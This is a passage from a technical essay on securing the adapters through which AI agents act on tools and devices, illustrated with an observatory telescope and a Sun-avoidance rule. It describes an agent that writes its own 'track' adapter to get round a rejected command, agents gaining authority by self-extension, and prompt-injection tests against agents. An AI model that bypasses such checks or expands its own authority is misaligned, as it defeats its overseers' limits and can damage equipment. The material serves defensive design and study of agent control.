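Many adapters also hold credentials that permit much more than the adapter needs to do. An adapter that closes issues on GitHub might use a token that can delete repositories. The extra permissions go unused while the adapter works correctly, but they determine how much damage a fault can do, especially if the agent chooses what the adapter acts on.

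Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

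According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use. The code for debugging output was correct when first written, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it.

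An adapter is in the same position as that compiler, because it acts with the owner's authority on data that the agent supplies. If `expose` let the agent name the image file, a program could name the file that stores the 30-degree limit. The adapter would then overwrite the limit with an image, and if the interpreter next started with no limit, any later program could point the telescope at the Sun.

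In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built an agent system in which almost every operation needs a capability, a token that defines its scope, such as certain folders or web hosts. The system handles credentials for Amazon's cloud separately. Amazon decides what they permit, and the tool that requests them receives the actual values, so even with capabilities, a person still has to choose credentials with narrow permissions.

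Some operations cause code to run elsewhere. GitHub projects often set a workflow to run whenever a file changes, and a typical workflow runs the project's own tests. An adapter that only saves text files could therefore let an agent put commands in a test file and have GitHub run them, without using the operation that starts a workflow. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that software watching an agent's tool calls can miss what later processes or remote services do as a result.

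Retries are harder to notice because they look like good engineering. Suppose a program requests one refund and the shop pays it, but the shop's reply gets lost. The adapter's network library treats the request as failed and sends it again. The customer receives two refunds, but the interpreter's log shows only one.

Shivakumar and colleagues guard against this at the level of tool calls. Their monitor deducts each attempt from the agent's quota before the tool runs, so an agent allowed to send one email can't try again if the first attempt fails. The monitor would not count a retry inside the mail tool. Eisenach and colleagues record each call before making it, but don't guarantee that an outside service acts exactly once. If the system crashes after the service acts but before recording the result, the calling code has to work out what happened.

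An adapter that hides errors can also invalidate a check that the interpreter performed correctly. Suppose the observatory splits a long move into two short legs to keep the telescope away from the Sun. The first leg fails because a cable catches, but the adapter reports success. The second leg then starts from the original position and may follow an unchecked straight path across the Sun.

### The reference monitor

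The US Air Force faced an early version of this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, a device or another program against the user's permissions. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test. The operating systems of the day failed the last requirement because they had 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code ran without restrictions.

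The observatory's rule check can meet all three requirements. The agent can't edit the check or reach the mount without going through it, and the check fits on a page or two. But the check only approves requests, and other code then acts on them.

Anderson required the same control over any program that runs on a user's behalf, explicitly including the operating system's own service functions. An adapter is a service function for the agent, so the adapter for `point` should be able to move the mount and do nothing else. An adapter that runs with all the rights of the observatory's account falls well short of this standard, even if it never misuses them.

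The Anderson report also recommended a small language for secure database queries. Users should refer to data only by name and call only the functions their application needs, and the language should have no direct link to a general programming language. An action language follows much the same rules, but the `note` adapter breaks the last one by connecting a text field to the shell.

Anderson thought that some danger remained even with a restricted language. Its users would lack the tools to take over the machine directly, but they could still use nonsense values or unexpected interruptions to look for flaws. A programmer could also have planted a trap door, a hidden function that a particular input triggers. An adapter could have either weakness as easily as the interpreter could.

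### What recent agent designs trust

Several recent systems publish their trusted computing base. It usually includes adapters or something similar, though the word doesn't always mean the same thing.

In *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent reaches models, tools and storage through three adapters. One adapter handles all the tools, instead of one for each action. The security argument depends on the agent having no other path to these resources, so one forgotten password or open network connection can defeat it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their trusted base is large and that they haven't minimised it. They also leave open how to check that a tool does what its manifest declares. This is the second condition of the guarantee, so an observatory using this system would still have to inspect the adapter for `point`.

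Their trusted base also contains language models that classify content and judge actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is risky because, if a monitor correctly blocks forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can keep looking for the other 1%. An ordinary adapter is at least predictable enough to test and fix.

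In Zhang and colleagues' system, the trusted adapters connect a security gate to three existing agent programs and translate each proposed tool call into a form the gate can process. *Tether* (2026) also translates before it checks. Its agent writes ordinary terminal commands, and the system infers which abstract action each command represents. *Tether* rightly includes this inference in its trusted base, since the policy would approve the wrong action if the system classified a command that deletes files as one that lists them. At the observatory, the translation comes after the check, but in both cases the action that runs may differ from the one approved.

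Formal proofs reduce the amount of code people have to trust, but they don't cover the software outside the proof. Eisenach and colleagues wrote their system in Lean, whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. They still trust Lean itself, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel and programs such as Git. They also trust the code that connects each kind of operation to the operating system, which they call a provider. For example, they prove that undoing a file edit restores the old contents, but they trust that the provider behaves like the operation in the proof.

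Shivakumar and colleagues also use Lean, and state the assumption that "Tools must perform only declared effects." *Agent libOS* (2026) tries to limit this trust by relying on each provider only as far as its declared boundary. But it notes that a tool server started on the same machine runs as native code under the host's account. Unless something else restricts that server, a fault in it can reach anything the account can.

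*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a shorter list of trusted components: the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks where data came from, and the monitor that applies the policy. That may be enough to control which actions run, but it isn't enough for the observatory, where the solstice program was a permitted action with permitted arguments.

### Thin adapters over tested code

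It makes sense to keep adapters short, since someone has to trust them. Menzo and colleagues recommend this for particle physics, where researchers already have simulation and analysis programs they have tested for years. If such a program checks its inputs, returns structured results and reports useful errors, the tool that an agent calls can be a thin adapter, and the difficult calculations stay in the tested program. Reviewers then have to check only that the agent calls, configures and combines the operations correctly, whereas code that an agent writes from scratch needs checking every time.

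An observatory can do the same by using the manufacturer's driver. The adapter for `point` might then take 20 lines, most of them for converting units, waiting for the mount and handling errors. A person could read all three adapters in an hour. If the adapter controlled the motors directly, it would also have to handle acceleration, gear errors and the limits of the mount's travel, and reviewing it might take days.

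A short adapter can still be wrong. A single missing division caused the solstice accident, even though all the code beneath the adapter was sound. But a reader has a fair chance of noticing such an omission in a short adapter. Testing covers only the ways people have used a program. If every astronomy program sends the driver a number between 0 and 24, the driver's developers may never have tried 150.

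An adapter can also do too little. A camera library may accept any file path, and an adapter that forwards the path unchanged lets the agent use any path too. Menzo and colleagues list narrowing the interface to meaningful operations as a benefit of tools, and confining an agent requires it. The adapter for `expose` should generate the file name, save only in the night's image folder and never overwrite an existing file. These restrictions take a few more lines of code, and a reviewer should look for them first because leaving them out causes no error in normal use.

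## Letting an AI write the adapters

A current coding model can write a 20-line adapter in a minute or two. In the earlier cost example, AI help cut the work on 12 adapters from 24 days to 6. But adapters are trusted code, and the risk of having an AI write them depends largely on who deploys them.

### Three arrangements

Suppose the observatory wants its agent to close the dome in high wind. The language needs a new action, `close_dome`, and an adapter for it.

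With a reviewed draft, an AI writes the adapter and a person reads it before release. With automatic release, an AI writes the adapter and software installs it once it passes tests and scans. With self-extension, the running agent finds it has no way to close the dome, writes an adapter mid-task and uses it immediately.

| Arrangement | Who decides what authority to add | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed draft | The reviewer, by approving the code and its credentials | Before each release |
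| Automatic release | Whoever wrote the checks and issued the credentials | In advance, without seeing the adapter |
| Self-extension | The agent, up to whatever its account permits | During the task |

Automatic release is only as safe as its checks. Checks that test only whether the dome closes will also pass an adapter that can open it in the rain. Having a reviewer who approves every draft without reading it is the same as automatic release with no checks.

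### How often AI-written integration code is wrong

The benchmarks closest to adapter writing test models on writing server programs and code that calls web services. In BaxBench, a model writes a complete server program to implement an OpenAPI specification. The benchmark then runs functional tests and simulated attacks on the program in an isolated container.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran 28 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 in a single call, and with Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. FastAPI and Flask are Python frameworks for web servers. Each cell gives the number of programs that worked, then the number that also withstood every attack.

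| Security instructions | Opus 4.5, FastAPI | Opus 4.7 agent, FastAPI | Opus 4.7 agent, Flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 / 17 | 23 / 16 | 24 / 18 |
| General requirements selected for the task | 21 / 18 | 18 / 15 | 19 / 16 |
| The exact weaknesses tested | 27 / 23 | 22 / 20 | 18 / 15 |

Without security instructions, 57 to 64% of the programs both worked and withstood the attacks. Farinha argues that the others fell short partly because nobody told the model which protections the task needed. On 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, stating the requirements raised the share that passed every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%. Farinha wrote the requirements and ran each task only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a request for an adapter should probably state the adapter's limits, such as which folder it may write to.

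The table also shows a problem for automatic release. The general requirements made Opus 4.5 fail six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, its code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a shorter one. A release system that relied on such tests would reject the stricter program and install the looser one.

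Newer models can do better. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 other tasks, with five sessions per task. On average, 94.2% of the programs worked, 87.1% were secure and 86.7% were both. Also asking for secure code raised the secure share to 91.2%, but fewer programs worked, so the share that were both working and secure hardly changed.

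Other tests give lower figures. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six frontier models 450 tasks without mentioning the security risk in each, and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate of 11 new models, at 68% on 80 security tasks. Veracode sells code-security tools, so it has an interest in low scores. These benchmarks also tend to use tasks that invite a particular mistake, and a thin adapter for a telescope may offer fewer chances to make one.

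According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), every frontier agent tested copied vulnerabilities from the surrounding code, so a developer who asks for a new adapter in the style of existing ones may get their flaws too. In 69.9% of later reviews, on average, the agents recognised the vulnerabilities they had introduced. A review by the same model is therefore worth running, but it would miss these vulnerabilities about three times in ten.

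Models are less dependable at repairing such flaws than at finding them. In *SecProbe* (2026), the best agent tested fully repaired the code in 28% of its runs on 353 vulnerability tasks, although many of the other attempts improved it. An automatic release system shouldn't treat a fault as fixed just because an AI has found it.

These tests all concern possible attacks, but an adapter can also fail by making the wrong request. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) introduced WAPIIBench, which has 395 tasks, one for each operation of four web APIs, including Google Calendar and Slack. The model completes a piece of JavaScript, and the benchmark runs the code in a closed environment and compares the request it makes with the correct one. The open models tested were wrong most of the time. They chose the wrong operation, left out required arguments or invented new ones.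 Frontier models would probably do much better.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested two ways to reduce these errors. Restricting the output to what the API's specification allows eliminated illegal addresses and arguments, and roughly tripled average correctness when the model had to write the whole request. Adding documentation to the prompt also helped with whole requests, but when the prompt already named the operation, it slightly lowered correctness because models added optional parameters that the task didn't need. In a calendar API, such a parameter might cause every guest to be emailed about a small change.

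A conventional generator such as AutoMCP avoids most of these errors because no model writes the calls, so it is the better choice where a good specification exists.

### Writing adapters from a manual

Many services and devices have only a manual written for people. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *ToolFactory*, which reads such documentation and produces tools an agent can call. They annotated 167 documents, covering 744 operations, in a common JSON format, and used them to train and test the system. They also used it to build an agent for research on glycomaterials (materials based on sugars). Mastouri and colleagues point out that developers still have to set up authentication and the server address by hand.

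Ni and colleagues describe API documentation as often inconsistent and incomplete. This matters for safety because a model may fill a gap with a plausible guess, and the finished adapter doesn't show which details came from the documentation. A developer could ask the model to quote the passage behind each unit and limit, and to leave the value blank if no passage supports it. A person can then check each quotation against the documentation without reading any code.

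### When the adapter and its tests share a mistake

Suppose the manual for the observatory's camera gives `duration` as the length of the exposure but omits the unit. The camera reads the value in milliseconds, but the model writes the adapter to send seconds, so `expose 300s` sends the number 300 and the camera takes a 0.3-second exposure. The tests still pass because they use a simulated camera written by the same model, which also treats 300 as seconds. To the agent, which runs on the same model, the log appears to show the 300-second exposures it requested.

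This is a shared misunderstanding: one wrong reading of the manual affects the adapter, the tests and the programs, so they all agree with one another. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong and c the share of those whose tests contain the same mistake. If the tests miss a share m of the other wrong drafts, the share of all drafts that are wrong and still pass is

p × (c + (1 − c)m)

If p is 13.3%, the failure rate of Sonnet 5.5 above, and we assume m is 10%, then 1.3% of drafts are wrong but pass when the tests never share the mistake. If c is 28.5%, the rate of shared errors that Hamdi and colleagues found in failed attempts, the figure is 4.7%, more than three times as high. These rates come from different kinds of task, so the result is only a rough guide.

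Running the same model again may not help. In the Sonnet 5.5 test, the model wrote a program that was both working and secure in at least one of five sessions for 42 of the 48 tasks. It failed in all five sessions on the other six, and the overall average implies that it succeeded almost every time on the 42. Most of the failures therefore recurred in every session, so a majority vote among five drafts would not have caught them.

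von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, had to deal with this problem when they used GPT-5 to write new benchmark tasks along with their tests. Four different models wrote the trial solutions. When GPT-5 repaired a failing solution, it could see the error logs but not the test code, so it couldn't simply fit the solution to a faulty test. At a later stage, it had to reach one verdict across all the solutions and tests before changing any of them. This was meant to stop the code and the tests from drifting away from the specification together. von Arx and colleagues still allow 15 minutes for a person to verify each task.

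Different models can also misread the same vague sentence in the same way. For the camera, the simplest independent check is to take one real photograph, which would come out nearly black.

### What a reviewer has to read

Having an AI draft an adapter saves the time it takes to write one, but someone still has to review every line as trusted code. This is quick for a small, fixed set of adapters. If a thin adapter takes 20 minutes to read, a person can review 12 in four hours, much less than the 18 days that AI help saved.

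Reviewing adapters becomes a serious load if the agent keeps proposing new ones. If one in ten of its 5,000 yearly tasks led to a new adapter, reviewing those 500 adapters would take 167 hours a year, which is all the time the language was supposed to save on reviewing programs.

Each new adapter must also be safe in combination with the others, because two permitted actions can together cause a forbidden effect. Three adapters form 3 pairs, 12 form 66 and 50 form 1,225. Most pairs are obviously harmless, but a reviewer has to know all the adapters to find the pairs that aren't.

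*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) warns that coding agents write code faster than any human team, and that this code can pass review without doing what it should. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that too many approval requests lead people to approve mechanically. They recommend asking for approval only of consequential actions, and showing the reviewer the operation, its target, its arguments and the sources that influenced it.

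A summary for an adapter could list the services it contacts, the files it can change and the credentials it holds. The list should come from the permissions the adapter runs with, because an AI that misread the manual may repeat its mistake if it also writes the summary.

### A limit that the agent can move

With a fixed set of adapters, a designer can work out once which effects they are able to cause and compare those with the permitted set S. If the agent can add adapters, that comparison soon goes out of date. Let R be the set of effects that the agent can reach and A(a) the authority of a new adapter a. Once the agent installs the adapter, it can reach

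R ∪ A(a)

The grammar may gain just one word, but unless someone restricts the adapter separately, that word can do anything the agent's account permits.

This can happen without any ill intent. Suppose an astronomer asks for pictures of a comet, which is often brightest when it is close to the Sun. The comet is 20 degrees from the Sun, so the interpreter rejects `point`. The agent then writes a `track` adapter, which does what its name suggests but sends the comet's coordinates straight to the mount, so the Sun rule never runs.

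Surapani and colleagues describe this as a "moving-target authorization problem". A person approves an agent with certain tools, but by the next call the agent may have different ones. For example, if it installs a software package, it can then do everything the package can do. The approval remains on record but no longer describes the running agent. They also consider it circular to let a model write the policy that governs it, because anyone who manipulates the model can then influence the policy.

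Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an agent's past success suggests it will use its authority well, but not that a new tool stays within the old limits. The test results and histories that would justify giving the agent more authority also often come from its own session. In the comet example, the agent could report truthfully that `track` had passed all its tests.

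Copies of an agent can also raise the total. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that edit their own code and keep several successful versions running. If each version inherits a $50 refund allowance, three versions can refund $150, although the owner approved only $50.

Self-written adapters also tend to accumulate. For example, `track` remains installed after the comet has gone. An agent that only adds adapters keeps gaining authority, whereas *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be able to shrink as well as grow, depending on current evidence and conditions.

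### Existing tool servers are faulty too

One objection is that people also write bad adapters and release them in a hurry, and studies of existing tool servers partly support it. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned 1,899 open-source servers. They found general security vulnerabilities, most often exposed credentials, in 7.2% of the servers, and tool descriptions that could manipulate an agent in 5.5%. They also found serious bugs in 14.4% and serious "code smells", meaning code that is hard to understand or maintain, in 66%. The scanners look for known patterns, so they would probably miss a mistake such as confusing hours with degrees.

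Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied faults that people had reported and closed. From 279 server projects they collected 407 reports related to the protocol and sorted them by where the fault arose:

| Where the fault arose | Share |
|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 31.7% |
| Between the server and the agent's software | 28.6% |
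| The server's own set-up | 27.5% |
| Documentation | 6.9% |
| Ordinary programming | 5.3% |

Most of the faults therefore arose where a component connects to another component or to its environment, which is also where adapters operate. In a survey of practitioners, the most common fault was mishandling a tool's response, which two thirds had encountered. Reports like these leave out faults that nobody noticed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) adds that many faulty servers return responses that look valid, so checks that look only for crashes or errors miss these faults.

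There are also signs that servers are deployed in haste. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth authentication. Between two measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which Padilla takes as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though some may have been short-lived experiments. Official vetting doesn't seem to help much. *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers by the security company TrendAI, found that servers with verification badges had nearly as many security issues on average as those without.

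These studies show that tool servers are often faulty. None of them separates servers written by people from those written by AI, so they don't show whether people or AI make more mistakes.

If a person reviews each adapter and decides what it may reach, it matters little whether a person or an AI wrote it. A carefully reviewed AI draft may well be safer than an unreviewed human one. Authorship also matters little when adapters are released automatically, as long as people choose which adapters to build and the agent can't change the checks or the credentials. In these cases, a team can compare error rates and use whichever author does better.

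The reply doesn't address the worry about self-extension, which would remain even if no adapter had bugs. The `track` adapter worked perfectly, but nobody responsible for the telescope had decided that the agent could point it there. A person who writes an adapter carelessly may set the limit in the wrong place, but the agent can't move that limit whenever a task requires more access.

Automatic release raises the same worry if the running agent can submit adapters and revise them until they pass. The checks then have to limit what an adapter can reach, as well as test whether it works, unless something outside the agent's control already limits every adapter it writes. Without either limit, the agent decides how much authority it has.

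## Limiting what an AI-written adapter can reach

Some recent systems let an agent write its own adapters without gaining authority from them. Eisenach and colleagues state the principle as "Capability grows; authority does not", using "capability" in its everyday sense of ability. In the notation used for `track`, a new adapter's authority A(a) must lie within R, the set of effects the agent can already reach, so R ∪ A(a) = R.

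The agent can still gain new abilities under this principle. Suppose it can move the telescope only by calling `point`, which applies the Sun rule every time. It can then write a `track` adapter that calls `point` once a minute to follow a comet, and the interpreter will reject any call that would aim the telescope too near the Sun. If the agent has the mount's network address instead, `track` can send the telescope anywhere, but so could the agent before it wrote `track`. The principle only preserves limits that someone has already set.

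### Code that holds only what it receives

To hold an adapter to the principle, a developer gives it only handles to the resources it needs, like the capabilities Hardy proposed. An adapter for closing the dome might look like this:

```python
def close_dome(dome, clock):
    dome.close()
    while not dome.is_closed():
        clock.wait(10)
```

If the function can touch nothing except `dome` and `clock`, a reviewer can tell from its first line that it can't move the telescope. In ordinary Python the reviewer can't be sure, because the function could import a network library and contact the mount directly. The language has to block such workarounds. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) does this for Scala with a "safe mode" that bans type casts and reflection, which could hide a program's use of a handle. Programs can then reach files, processes and the network only through one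 library.

The handle also has to be narrow. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files, accepts options and settings that start other programs, so an agent that can pass it any arguments can run almost anything. *Agent libOS* replaces the Git command line with a fixed list of operations, none of which changes Git's settings. It also turns off Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Writing that list required close study of Git, and other complicated programs would need similar work.

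### Checking the code before it runs

In L3M, the system that Eisenach and colleagues built, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them down as a program in Lean. One of their examples counts the TODO notes in a folder of source code. The program becomes a new tool when the agent next starts, without a person reading it, if it passes three checks:

1. **The seal.** The file must contain a single expression in a restricted vocabulary, which has no way to create a token (L3M's term for a handle) and no direct access to the operating system. L3M checks the file's form before it compiles anything, because compiling Lean code can itself run code.
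2. **The type.** The program must declare which kinds of effect it uses, from a list of eleven. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
3. **The surface.** L3M must allow programs to use the declared effects, and the agent must already hold tokens that cover them.

When the program runs, it receives the agent's tokens, and L3M's trusted providers check every call against the token's scope. For example, a file provider refuses a path that follows a link outside the permitted folders.

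Eisenach and colleagues prove some of this, including that an accepted program directly names only permitted functions. They argue, but don't prove, that the checks together confine the program. In particular, they don't prove that a malicious file can't affect the computer while L3M loads it.

They also measured how much work an agent can do under these limits. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work:

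| Set-up | Tasks solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, review off | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell, with self-written programs | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% |

Removing the shell from L3M reduced its successes by about a third. Letting the agent write its own programs recovered only one task, although the prompt did little to encourage it to write them. L3M trailed Claude Code even with a shell, so the lack of one explains only part of the gap between them. An observatory's agent would lose less without a shell, since it doesn't need to do general computer work.

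Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use the type checker of another language, Haskell. Their system, ELBA, works as follows:

1. The developer gives it a request, a list of definitions the code may use, and the type that the result must have.
2. The model writes a Haskell expression.
3. The compiler checks the expression against the definitions and the type. If it fails, the error goes back to the model for another try.
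4. ELBA runs the expression only after it passes.

This can confine a program because a Haskell function's type also specifies what effects the function may have. In one example, an agent compiles reference lists and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer's library wraps each entry it fetches in a `Trusted` value, which only the library can create, and its file-writing function accepts only these values. Haskell's ordinary file-writing function has a different effect type, so a program that calls it fails the check. Over 100 tasks, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no errors in the authors, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong and used about 65 times as many input tokens.

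A harder test used simulated office tasks in Slack, with an attacker's instructions planted in some of the messages. The models resisted all the ordinary attacks even without ELBA's policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making any agent that read the planted text treat it as its instructions. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model. With policies, no attack succeeded in 735 runs for each of four models. But the policies also blocked legitimate work, which cut the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

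The models had little difficulty writing typed Haskell, averaging 0.13 retries per run and giving up in 7 of 2,688 runs. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees still holds when a model writes part of the program. But the guarantee depends on the developer's library. If the library includes a function that sends raw coordinates to a mount, a well-typed program can call it.

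### Checking each call

Agent libOS lets an agent write new tools in TypeScript while it runs, and treats that code as untrusted. A tool can't import other code, and its only connection to the system is a single function, `libos.syscall`. Requests made through it go to the same code that handles built-in tools. That code carries out a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent's process is still active.
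- It has permission for this operation on this resource.
- The operation is within the limits of the current task.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- The budget has room for it.
- It is one of the system's defined operations.

A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission, so an agent can't exceed its limits by persuading a reviewer to approve a request. A separate check determines whether the data in a request may go to the request's recipient. These checks run when the tool makes the call, so they can use the actual arguments, including values the tool has just computed.

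In 33 scripted tasks, the system blocked every unauthorised effect and allowed all 119 permitted ones. A simple wrapper that ran the same scripts without the system's checks performed 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorised. This is a weak comparison because the wrapper was designed without those checks. Removing one safeguard at a time was more informative, because it showed what some of them contributed. For example, without the isolation between agents' stored data, two unauthorised effects got through.

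The paper states that this is not a proof of confinement for arbitrary TypeScript. The trusted code includes the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the providers. It is also much larger than an observatory's interpreter, with 8,903 automated tests. The paper's sole author used AI tools for some of the development and reviewed their output. So AI has contributed to the trusted code in this design, as well as to the tools that code confines.

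### Filling in a form

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model fill in a form instead of writing code, and a fixed compiler turns the form into a guard that blocks certain actions. The form specifies one of six rule types, its parameters, and a message for the agent when the rule blocks an action. One rule type requires one action to come before another, which would suit the observatory's rule about focusing before an exposure.

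The model proposes a rule after seeing records of failed and successful attempts at a task. The compiler rejects parameters that don't fit the rule type. Software then replays the records to find out which actions the guard would have blocked, without running the model or the task again. It accepts a guard that would have

- blocked at least one action in 30% or more of the failed attempts
- blocked no more than 15% of the useful actions in the reference records
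- blocked no more than 10% of the actions in successful attempts.

If the guard fails, the model gets examples of its mistakes and tries again, for up to three rounds.

Zhao and colleagues compared guards with the same lessons written in plain English. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments, agents broke the rule in 70% of episodes whether or not the prompt stated it. Guards reduced the rate to zero. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate was 40% with no added rule, 39% with the written rule and 1% with guards. Agents' average scores also rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop.

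Writing the rules took about 21,000 tokens for each type of ScienceWorld task, or roughly 20 cents at $10 per million. Average scores with these rules were within a point of those with hand-written guards in both environments, but the ScienceWorld comparison was too noisy to show that the two are equally good. The method produced accepted rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types.

This kind of guard can't add authority, because it only blocks actions. It can still do harm by blocking the wrong one, such as `close_dome` when it starts to rain. Learning from failures is also a poor way to find the Sun rule, since the first failure would ruin the camera.

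An observatory could apply the idea behind MetaAct's guards to adapters. The AI would fill in a form with the device's command, the unit of each argument and the signal that the movement has finished, and a fixed compiler would write the code from it. The form would have no field for a shell command, so the AI couldn't put one in the adapter, but it could still enter the wrong unit.

| Design | Who writes what | What it checks | What stays trusted | Faults that remain |
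|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | AI writes a Lean program; people write the providers and grant the tokens | Before loading: vocabulary, declared effects and tokens. At each call: the token's scope | Lean, the providers, the operating system | Wrong arguments within a token's scope; possible harm during loading |
| ELBA | AI writes Haskell code; people write the library and its types | Before running: types. At each call: file paths and data flow, if the library enforces them | Haskell, the library and the code behind it | Wrong values of the right type; gaps in the policy |
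| Agent libOS | AI writes a TypeScript tool; people choose the providers, permissions and task limits | At each call: permission, limits, approval, budget and the data's destination | The runtime, the providers, the operating system | Harmful uses of a permitted action; flaws in the sandbox |
| MetaAct | AI fills in a form; people write the compiler and rule types | Before use: parameters and past behaviour | The compiler, the records, the code that carries out actions | Dangers the form can't express or the records don't show; blocked useful actions |

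In L3M, ELBA and Agent libOS, the AI-written code sits on top of a layer that people provide. If the observatory has no handle for its dome, an agent can't create one by writing `close_dome`. Somebody has to supply the code that controls the dome's motor and decide who may use it. This layer reduces how much AI-written code people have to trust, but people still have to do some of the adapter work.

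### A sealed adapter can still point at the Sun

None of these designs would reliably prevent the solstice accident, in which an adapter sent degrees to a driver that expected hours. A sealed version of that adapter would hold only a handle for the mount. Its declaration that it moves the mount would be accurate, and it would pass L3M's three checks. If the driver function accepts any number, the value 150 would also pass ELBA's check. Agent libOS would confirm that the agent is allowed to move the mount.

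If hours and degrees were separate types, the Haskell compiler would reject an adapter that passed one as the other. But an adapter that divided by 24 instead of 15 could still label the wrong result as hours. The observatory could go further by copying the `Trusted` trick. The Sun check would produce a value of type `SafeTarget`, and the function that moves the mount would accept nothing else. An adapter could pass a `SafeTarget` along but couldn't create or change one.

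That arrangement puts the unit conversion below the adapter, in code that a person wrote. It also requires the check, the adapter and the mount function to share a language with strong enough types. A more general remedy is a second check on the numbers that the driver is about to receive:

```python
def slew(ra_hours, dec_degrees):
    if not (0 <= ra_hours < 24 and -90 <= dec_degrees <= 90):
        raise Refused("coordinates out of range")
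    if angle_to_sun(15 * ra_hours, dec_degrees) < 30:
        raise Refused("too close to the Sun")
    driver.slew(ra_hours, dec_degrees)
```

This function should be part of a separate program that holds the only connection to the mount. In the solstice example, its range test rejects 150, but it can miss other errors from the same faulty adapter. Suppose the agent asks for a target at 0.40 hours (6 degrees), about 76 degrees from the Sun. The adapter sends 6, which the range test accepts as a valid number of hours. The Sun is at 6 hours, so only the second test catches the error.

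The check protects the camera, but an adapter with the same fault could still point the telescope at the wrong stars and waste the night. If the check covers every way of moving the mount, the Sun rule would no longer depend on the adapter being correct.

### What a device check has to cover

The function above covers only one command at one moment. Many mounts also accept commands to turn at a given speed, or to redefine where they are pointing, as `sync` does. The checking program should reject these unless it has a rule for them. It also has to keep checking the mount's angle from the Sun after a movement ends. If the mount stops following the stars while pointing 35 degrees from the Sun, the Earth's rotation can bring the Sun within 30 degrees in about 20 minutes.

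Real telescopes have had checks like this for years. *The Digital Motion Control System for the Submillimeter Array Antennas* (2013) describes one for a group of radio telescopes whose cables can overheat when the antennas point near the Sun. A program on each antenna's control computer repeatedly calculates how long it will be until the Sun enters a zone, typically 25 degrees in radius, around the direction the antenna is pointing. If the time reaches zero, the program moves the antenna away. It also reroutes movements that would bring the Sun into this zone, and it works even when a person steers the antenna by hand. The program switches off if the hardware reports that the antenna is on its transporter or in its barn, so a false report would disable the check.

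Other instruments add a safeguard that limits the damage. *The PoGOLite control system and software* (2013), on a balloon-borne telescope, describes a program that rejects targets within 15 degrees of the Sun. If the telescope points there anyway, the program switches off a sensitive light detector. The scheduler in *Simons Observatory* (2024) checks the whole observing plan and leaves a 30-minute margin so people on site can protect the instrument by hand if every other safeguard fails.

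A device check fails if commands can bypass it. *Spectro Capture* (2026) describes software for small observatories that sends all its telescope movements through one routine, partly to handle coordinates consistently. That routine would be a convenient place for a Sun check. A check that covered only ASCOM requests would miss these movements, because the routine contacts the mount's control program directly instead of using ASCOM's command. To prevent such bypasses, the firewall or the mount's own settings must block connections from anything except the checking program.

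Some conditions are also easier to check at the device, particularly when several programs share it. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a laboratory agent made 465 tool calls during its main experiment, and software refused or deferred 12 requests. Checks in the agent's process stopped nine, mostly repeated or duplicate requests. A service on the instrument's computer stopped the other three, two because of competing claims on the instrument and one because the queue was full.

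### The cost per device

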